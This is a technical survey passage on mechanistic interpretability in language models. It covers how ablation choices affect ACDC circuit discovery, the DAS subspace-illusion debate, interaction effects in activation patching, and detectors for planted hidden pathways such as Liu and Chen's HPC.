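Conmy and colleagues used zero ablation to define the correct circuits for their compiled models, but in their main experiments they searched for circuits by resampling. They also ran ACDC with zero ablation. The scores below measure how well ACDC separated the edges in the reference circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation.

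| Task | Search by resampling | Search by zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| X-Proportion (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Resampling did better on the three language tasks, whose reference circuits came from studies that used means or values from other prompts. Zero ablation did better on the two compiled models, whose reference circuits assumed zeros. A researcher who tested only one group would wrongly conclude that one ablation is better in general.

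When Miller and colleagues used resampling to redefine the compiled circuits, ACDC and two other search methods recovered them perfectly. For ACDC, this shows that the mismatch was the problem. The other two methods may have improved for another reason, since Miller and colleagues also switched them from ablating nodes to ablating edges.

However, Conmy and colleagues knew that resampling would miss components that depend only on position, and they describe randomising the position information in their corrupted inputs to prevent this. That should have made the missing edge detectable, so it is unclear why their resampling scores were still so low, unless those runs left the positions unchanged.

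The ablation also changes what ACDC finds in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on IOI several times at the same threshold, varying the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy with resample ablation, compared with 2,195 edges and 88% accuracy with zero ablation.

The extra edges may carry constant information that resampling leaves in place, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zeros can also disrupt later layers without removing useful information, which would make unimportant edges look necessary. The edge counts don't show how much each effect contributes.

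The core of a circuit is sometimes the same under either ablation method. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues found the same three known heads with both methods at the same threshold.

### Does each question have one right ablation?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name.

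One objection is that the ambiguity lies in the research question, and that a clear question already determines the right ablation. On this view, a researcher should remove constant information too when asking which parts would reproduce a behaviour from scratch, but keep it when asking which parts distinguish one name from another.

The objection is partly right, and it also shows that the contrast between zeros and means is too simple. Replacing activations with their mean over ordinary web text would largely remove the information that a name comes next, because most web text doesn't call for a name. The data used to compute the mean can therefore matter more than the choice between zeros and means.

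But a clear question doesn't settle everything. Mean ablation and resampling can draw on the same three-name sentences, in which case both keep the grammar they share and remove the names of the original prompt. There is no obvious difference in the task, yet the IOI circuit scores differently. Let *c* be what the circuit computes, *r* the activations outside it and *f* the model's output:

mean ablation = f(c, average of r)

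resampling, averaged over many draws = average of f(c, r)

The two results are equal if *f* is linear in *r*, but transformers are not linear.

To decide whether two ablations disagree because they define different tasks, a researcher can try to name the information that one keeps and the other removes. In X-Proportion, that information is position. When the ablations differ only in the size of the reference set or the order of averaging, there is no such information, and the different scores reflect bias or arithmetic. The claim that the ablation defines the task explains all of the compiled model's results but only some of the IOI results.

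### Circuits under optimal ablation

Li and Janson looked for circuits while replacing the excluded parts with the least harmful constants. This isn't practical with ACDC because the best constants depend on the circuit, so the algorithm would have to find new ones for every edge it tested.

They developed another search method, uniform gradient sampling, which gives every edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. During training, some edges carry a mixture:

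value = α × original + (1 − α) × replacement

The search uses the gradient with respect to α to estimate whether keeping the edge would help, and adjusts the edge's probability accordingly. It learns the constants at the same time. Each component has one constant, which it sends along all its ablated edges at every token position except the first, which holds a fixed padding token with no information about the prompt.

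On IOI, the best 1,000-edge circuits had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under paired resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest losses on Greater-Than. It can therefore yield a smaller circuit for the same loss.

The search algorithm affects which circuit is found about as much as the ablation method does. Under paired resampling, Li and Janson's search found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a loss of 0.220. That circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss, and 48% less loss than the best ACDC circuit of similar size.

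Trained constants might make any circuit look good, so Li and Janson also tested random circuits with 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than. They trained the constants only briefly for this comparison to save computation.

| Replacement outside the circuit | IOI, random | IOI, optimised | Greater-Than, random | Greater-Than, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 1.010 | 0.033 |
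| Random resampling | 6.527 | 1.779 | 2.109 | 0.056 |
| Paired resampling | 4.264 | 0.191 | 1.785 | 0.021 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 0.900 | 0.029 |

Optimal constants don't appear to create the behaviour by themselves, since they helped the random circuits but not nearly enough to make them work. On IOI, a random circuit had about 15 times the loss of an optimised one with optimal constants, compared with 17 times under mean ablation and only 4 times under random resampling.

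The ablation method also affected how far manually found circuits fell short of the best ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% lower loss on Greater-Than. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the manual ones had 84–85% lower loss on IOI and 70–84% lower loss on Greater-Than.

Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, reasoning that careful manual studies probably found the important components. But they assume that the manual circuits are nearly right, which a circuit test should help establish. The manual circuits might instead omit useful edges, with the trained constants partly compensating for the omission.

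### Different circuits under the same ablation

Searches that use the same ablation method can still find different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues used zero ablation throughout one search and penalised edges that an earlier circuit had used. They obtained two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points produced circuits averaging 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

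A circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, which is a fairly loose criterion. When circuits from another search method had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every word, they were more alike. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either) rose from 6% to 34%. The metric can therefore affect which circuit a search finds even when the ablation stays the same.

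According to a comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, zero- or mean-ablating many nodes in a large graph can produce almost any result, because a circuit search can remove important nodes whose effects cancel out.

The smallest circuit that Chen, Jin and colleagues found has three edges and chooses the right name 87% of the time under zero ablation. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to head 10.7 and then to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 lowers the right name's score.

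This probably happens because the circuit keeps the input that determines what the head copies but removes the inputs that determine where it attends. If the head then attends evenly to every word and lowers a name's score each time the name appears, it lowers John's score twice and Mary's once, leaving Mary ahead.

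## How can an off-manifold intervention give the right answer by the wrong mechanism?

An intervention can change a model's answer as a hypothesis predicts and still bypass the mechanism that normally produces that answer. The three-edge IOI circuit may be an example, since it picks the right name through a head that lowers that name's score in the full model. The risk is greatest when the intervention creates off-manifold states, because later layers were not trained to respond to them.

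An intervention can go off-manifold even when it uses values from real runs. In the earlier disc example, mixing coordinates from two points on a circle of radius *r* gave a point *r*√2 from the centre.

### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured this displacement for three popular methods in Llama-based models:

- Mean-difference patching takes the average activations of two groups of inputs and adds the difference to an activation, to move it from one group to the other.
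- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Researchers often put its reconstruction, which is never perfect, back into the model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in the activations and swaps only the component along it.

Earth mover's distance is the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form another. For all three methods, this distance was larger between natural and altered activations than between two sets of natural activations. Mean-difference patching moved activations away from natural ones even in a setting where it reliably changes the model's behaviour as intended, so a high success rate doesn't show that the activations stayed natural. But distance alone can't establish whether the displacement matters.

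### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two activations. Adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other may create a pair that never occurs naturally, but the sum stays the same, so the output does too. Similarly, if a layer's output depends only on whether a value is positive, changing that value from 8 to 3 doesn't change the output.

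Pernicious divergence either switches on a pathway that natural runs never use or changes behaviour that the test doesn't check. To illustrate the first kind, Grant and colleagues built a small network that reads four numbers, h1 to h4, and assigns an input to class A if three units add up to more than zero:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

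Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B state.

| State | h1 to h4 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
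| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states count as A, as intended. But the first gets its whole score from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the answers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The example of the second kind adds a third class, C, to the network, along with a context value that the patch doesn't touch. On natural states, the network answers C only if the context value is above 1.25, but on the first patched state 0.75 is enough. A test that kept the context value near zero would show the intended switch to A but miss this side effect.

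How much harm a divergence does depends on the claim. Adding 5 and subtracting 5 is harmless to a claim about what the next layer computes as a whole, but not to a claim about what each activation contributes. A researcher may make such a change on purpose to check that the layer ignores it. Similarly, a patch that works through unit 3 is good evidence that the vector can push the network towards A, but poor evidence about how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

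### Distributed alignment search

DAS addresses a real limitation of ordinary patching. A network may store a variable as a pattern across many neurons that also store other things, so swapping a whole component changes too much and swapping one neuron changes too little. DAS searches for the pattern in five steps:

1. State a hypothesis, such as "GPT-2 small records whether the repeated name came first or second".
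2. Choose a place in the network and a starting direction *v* of length 1.
3. Run the model on a source input and a base input that differ in this variable, and replace the base activation's component along *v* with the source's.
4. Adjust *v* by gradient descent until the output matches what the hypothesis predicts, keeping the model's weights fixed.
5. Repeat the swap on new pairs of inputs and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

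The swap in step 3 is

new activation = base + (*v* · source − *v* · base) × *v*

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers in step 5. The method can also learn several directions at once, which together form a subspace. Training rewards only the final output, so it can select a direction that produces the predicted answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

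### The subspace illusion

A network with three internal values is enough to show how this can go wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use one equivalent to the following:

output = e + 2d

The value e equals the input's class, which is +1 or −1. The value d is always 0. A third value, c, also equals the class but does not affect the output. Therefore, e alone determines the network's output.

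Now take a −1 run, where (c, d) is (−1, 0), and swap in the component along *v* = (1, 1)/√2 from a +1 run, where (c, d) is (1, 0). The components along *v* are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so they differ by √2. Multiplying √2 by *v* gives (1, 1), and

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The swap has set d to 1, a value it never takes naturally. The output becomes −1 + 2 × 1 = +1, which is what a researcher would expect from a direction that encodes the class. Yet e still has its old value, and swapping c and d in any other obvious way leaves the output alone:

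| Swapped from the +1 run | (c, d, e) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| c | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| d | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| c and d together | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |
| e | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

The direction works because c differs between the classes and d can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like c disconnected and one like d dormant. Swapping along either one alone could not change the answer, but swapping along their sum turns variation in c into a change in d.

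### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second, and name mover heads read it from layer 9 onwards. The layer 8 MLP sits between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

They used DAS to learn one direction in this block's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each swapped-in value came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. The middle column below shows how much the logit difference fell. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average, and above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

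| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part of that direction that its output reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

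Swapping the MLP activation only along the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, whereas swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the part that plays the role of c is removed from it. The block has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output and could contain such a part.

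The residual-stream direction, by contrast, keeps most of its effect when restricted to what the name movers read. It is also similar to the direction their attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find a faithful direction as well as an illusory one.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used different names and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, even though a random MLP can't have learned to represent the order of names.

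They found a more extreme version in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Intervening along a learned direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and swapping the whole activation did almost nothing. In layers 20–35, an edit made with the ROME method closely resembled an intervention along a single direction, which also failed without its ignored part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

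Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The signal passes through the residual stream, so the block receives it even if it doesn't use it. The block's hidden activations will then usually vary with the signal along some direction, as they do along c. They will also contain a direction, like d, that can write the signal to the output, because the block can write in any direction. DAS can produce the misleading direction by combining these two.

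### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the geometry will be common, but regard it as an ordinary fact about distributed representations.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for illusions rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the three-value network, the output depends only on e + 2d. The part of the e direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), in the order (c, d, e). They calculate that swapping along this vector keeps just 20% of the effect, so the check would classify e itself as an illusion.

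This calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling actually restores the whole effect. The swap then gives (−1, 0.8, −0.6), and the output is 1.6 − 0.6 = +1. Rescaling also restores the whole effect for the illusory direction, which keeps 40% without rescaling, more than e does. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and every projection lies along it. The check is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output depends on 768 dimensions.

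Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of answers right on the IOI task, but the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction even when the output barely changes. For instance, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

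That example doesn't fit the IOI result very well. There, a 46.7% fall in the logit difference cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer rarely flips. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got nearly the same accuracies, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues agree, so the dispute is about whether the DAS result would have misled anyone. This depends on whether a researcher looks at flipped answers or at logit differences.

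The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't transfer to other facts. Testing on new facts would rule out many directions of this kind, though the IOI direction did generalise to new names and sentences.

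The underlying disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. In the three-value network, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 2 and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 2, so c and d can be described either as unused or as containing two class signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't define the true explanation, and that a rotation of the three values would make their illusory direction look like the faithful one. They still prefer the first description for real MLPs, because near-perfect cancellation in block after block seems unlikely and the directions appear even with random weights. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

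Evidence is mixed on how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and found that DAS readily used them. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but only for a version of DAS that was prevented from using the model's main directions. These counts don't include pathways in which each neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual.

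### When a part does more than the whole

Swapping a learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation, even though the direction is only part of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole, exactly in a linear network and approximately in others. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

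For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any one direction is approximately

largest effect = ½ × (*w* · Δ + |*w*| × |Δ|)

Here Δ is the difference between the two activations, *w* is how strongly the output responds to each value, and the bars denote length. In the three-value network, Δ is (2, 0, 2) and *w* is (0, 2, 1). Swapping all three values changes the output by *w* · Δ = 2, from −1 to +1. Swapping along the single direction with the largest effect changes it by ½ × (2 + √5 × √8), or about 4.16, from −1 to 3.16. That direction mixes c and d with e, so anyone who judged directions by the size of their effect would prefer the mixture to e itself.

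DAS normally trains on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the intervention's effect grows, until the model is almost certain of the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Intervening on the DAS direction had three times that effect when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, and 2.0 to 4.8 times across six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of changing the whole input. The excess therefore reflects how they trained the direction more than how the network normally uses it.

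Inside the network, intervening along DAS directions also changed the output at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Most of these changes were small, and they came largely from altering how strongly later heads attended to the edited position. This resembles the subspace illusion, but Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call it an illusion or hidden structure.

A direction can be useful even if some of its effect is excess. In the IOI results above, the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so some of its effect is excess, but there is good independent evidence that the name movers read it. The MLP direction's effect, in contrast, is all excess.

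### Interaction effects in ordinary patching

Swapping a whole component avoids the problem of choosing a direction, but the new activation still has to combine with the rest of a run on another input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect then includes an interaction between the two. They compare four runs, in which the component and the rest of the model each receive either clean or corrupted values:

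interaction = (both clean) − (only the component clean) − (only the rest clean) + (both corrupted)

Damaging a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run differ by exactly this amount:

effect of damaging = effect of restoring + interaction

Suppose the output is the component's value multiplied by a value from the rest of the model. In the corrupted run both values are 0, and in the clean run the component's value is 3 and the other is 1. Damaging the component in the clean run lowers the output by 3, from 3 to 0. Restoring it in the corrupted run has no effect, because 3 × 0 is still 0. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is 3. It would be 6 if the component's clean and corrupted values were twice as far apart.

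More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit:

size of the interaction ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

If the later layers are linear between the states involved, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction. As the patched activations of six IOI heads were moved gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

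Similar prompts should therefore give more consistent results than dissimilar ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of damaging each one, then by the effect of restoring it. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.996. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The rankings agreed even less in some larger models, with correlations of 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

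Restoring name mover head 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. But damaging it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Duplicate token heads show the reverse pattern. Restoring one does almost nothing because the three-name prompt contains no repeated name to detect. Nearly all of the effect of damaging one is interaction.

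In the multiplication example, the interaction is what the model computes, not an error, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting it as information about how components depend on one another. It becomes misleading when a researcher credits the whole effect to one component. Compiled models often don't show this problem. In 99 of 129 programs from a benchmark of compiled transformers, the interaction was practically zero throughout, so a patching method can work well there and still work poorly on a trained model.

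Groups of components interact too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with values from the three-name prompts. Replacing the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 if the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 if the circuit's outputs had already been replaced. Those 118 heads therefore helped the model when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit's outputs had been replaced.

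## Can misleading interventions be detected or prevented?

When an intervention on a real model produces the predicted answer, researchers can't look up whether it worked through the model's normal mechanism, because that mechanism is what they are trying to discover. This also makes warning signs hard to test, since testing them requires known examples of misleading interventions, which an ordinary language model doesn't provide.

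The pathways that Liu and Chen planted in September 2026 provide such examples. Their four models, from smallest to largest, were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off again, they knew which interventions depended on the pathways.

### Planting a hidden pathway

Liu and Chen used two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

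A planted pathway consists of extra units in a later MLP block. Each unit responds to one direction, *u*, in the block's input:

unit's output = max(0, *u* · input − threshold)

The threshold is slightly above the highest value of *u* · input on any benchmark prompt. If the highest value is 5 and the threshold is 5.2, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt, so the model behaves as it did before. An intervention that raises the value to 6 makes the unit output 0.8, which can push the model towards one of the answers.

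The pathways came in four types, which differ in where this output goes:

| Type | Where the output goes | What looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to the scores of the possible next words | A unit that is normally off |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | The neurons' values |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each capped at its natural limits | Only the combination of values |

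Liu and Chen then compared the model's answers after each intervention, once with the pathways on and once with them off. In a wrong-mechanism success, the model gives the predicted answer only when the pathways are on. The study covered 1,405,500 interventions, including swaps of whole activations, mean-difference patches of varying strength, and swaps along directions learned by DAS.

### Why distance is a poor warning sign

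Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

An obvious approach is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and a local-PCA distance, which fits a flat surface to the 30 nearest natural activations and measures how far the edited one lies from that surface. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Neither scored above 0.62 on either task.

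A score below 0.5 means that the misleading successes tended to lie *closer* to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer by activating a planted pathway, while changing it through the normal mechanism often takes a larger edit. This result may partly reflect the benchmark's design, because Liu and Chen made the planted units strong. Hidden pathways that arose in training might need larger edits.

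Liu and Chen also tested distance in a small synthetic network. Thresholds set to catch 90% of the harmful cases also flagged 93–100% of the harmless ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) offers a possible reason. It argues that later layers pull a perturbed activation back towards natural ones, and that steering works by moving the activation into a different natural region. If so, two edits of the same size could have very different effects.

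Distance looks more useful when the evaluation includes failed interventions. The local-PCA distance then scored 0.53–0.84 at identifying interventions in which the planted pathway accounted for most of the decision. But researchers usually base claims about mechanisms on successful interventions.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models used to train chatbots, flags patches with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance accounts for how widely natural activations vary in each direction. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in reward between two responses, and harmless otherwise.

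The first step's threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. For activations of *d* numbers, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations from their mean is *d*, so with 4,096 numbers an ordinary activation lies about 64 from the mean. The second step doesn't separate good patches from bad ones, because a patch that works through the normal mechanism should also have a large effect. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, Mahalanobis distance scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82.

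Grant and colleagues proposed a more informative check. They take the part of the edited activation that lies off the local surface, add this displacement to other natural activations, and see whether the output changes. This tests whether the displacement has any effect, but in states other than the one the intervention created. They warn that the check may fail when a displacement matters only in some contexts.

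### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the intervention. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and the logit difference.
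3. Run it again, clamping each later neuron to its natural range for that answer. A value above the range becomes the upper limit, and a value below it becomes the lower limit.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer has disappeared.

If the logit difference is positive, the score is

HPC = (logit difference − logit difference after clamping) / typical natural logit difference

When the logit difference is negative, the signs in the numerator are reversed, and any negative result is then set to zero. For example, if the typical natural difference is 4, an intervention produces a difference of 3, and clamping reduces it to −1, the score is (3 − (−1)) / 4 = 1. Values outside the natural range therefore contributed 4 to the logit difference, as much as the typical natural difference.

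The small network from the previous section shows why this can work. Unit 3 is 0 in both natural A states. Clamping it to 0 removes the first patched state's entire score but doesn't change the second's.

The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models and two tasks. The first column of scores covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons outside their natural range.

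| Detector | Single neurons out of range | Only the combination unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' check | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC does well in the first column partly because the pathways there have the property it is designed to detect. When the units are silent, clamping has almost the same effect as switching the pathway off, which is the test Liu and Chen used to define a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these results as a sanity check.

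The exact scores are also somewhat unstable. On GPT-2's gender task, HPC averaged 0.83–0.87 across experimental settings, but only 0.68–0.77 when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all settings. Rerunning one setting on a different graphics processor lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

In-range pathways are the harder test because every neuron stays within its natural range. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 on natural prompts, but one is always low when the other is high. Setting both to 1 creates a state that never occurs naturally, and clamping each neuron to its own range would not correct it. On the three larger models, HPC scored only 0.39–0.70 on these pathways.

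The version with projection starts by moving each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations that led to the same answer. This can remove an unusual combination of values even if each value is ordinary. Projection raised the in-range scores to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the gender task, the scores reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so projection doesn't solve the problem reliably.

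### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen measured how often DAS relied on the planted pathways by training it on gender-task models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. The planted pathway accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and pathway type.

DAS doesn't always use the shortcut. On the agreement task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the planted pathway dominated at most 7% of successes, compared with 47–76% in Qwen.

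Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal: the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2, restricted DAS still changed the gender answer in 12–26% of tests with these three types of pathway, and the planted pathway dominated every success. A researcher who saw only the answers could have concluded that the remaining directions encode gender.

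### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models, which had no planted pathways. They counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. With whole-activation swaps, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

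Restricted DAS can also succeed without a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the direction DAS had already found, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes was suspect. The natural signal may extend beyond the excluded directions, as critics of the subspace illusion argued.

In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task were suspect after the same exclusions, which is the earlier figure of about 30%. On the gender task, 10 of 71 were suspect. All of these cases involved edits at the last token that drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. HPC can also overstate how much a decision depends on unusual values if later layers react to the clamping.

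To find out what the low rates elsewhere mean, Liu and Chen applied the same cutoff to models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. This positive control allows a rough calculation:

share flagged = true share × share that the test catches

If hidden pathways in real models resemble the visible planted ones, the test catches at least 80% of them, so a flagged share of 0.8% implies a true share of at most about 1%. If they resemble the in-range planted ones, the test catches at most 2.6%, and the same flagged share would be consistent with a true share of 30% or more. The results are therefore evidence that pathways like the visible ones are rare, but they provide almost no information about pathways like the in-range ones. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last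 token, so it doesn't cover pathways that run through attention or other positions.

### Training an intervention to stay natural

Another approach is to prevent the problem while DAS is learning. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss, which penalises edited activations for straying from a natural target. Suppose a swap should make the subject of a sentence plural and leave a second noun singular. The target is then the average activation over natural prompts with a plural subject and a singular second noun. The loss is

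counterfactual latent loss = ½ × (distance to target)² − ½ × (cosine similarity to target)

total loss = DAS loss + ε × counterfactual latent loss

The weight ε sets how strongly training favours natural-looking activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, small values of ε moved the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

Grant and colleagues also tried a modified loss on a synthetic classifier with ten classes. This loss acts only on the directions that carry the variables, and they trained with it in place of the usual DAS loss. The earth mover's distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, larger distances correlated with worse transfer, but the runs used three different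 combinations of losses, which could account for some of the correlation.

The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values. The dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. Averaging several natural activations can also produce an unnatural one, just as the average of points around a ring can fall in its empty centre.

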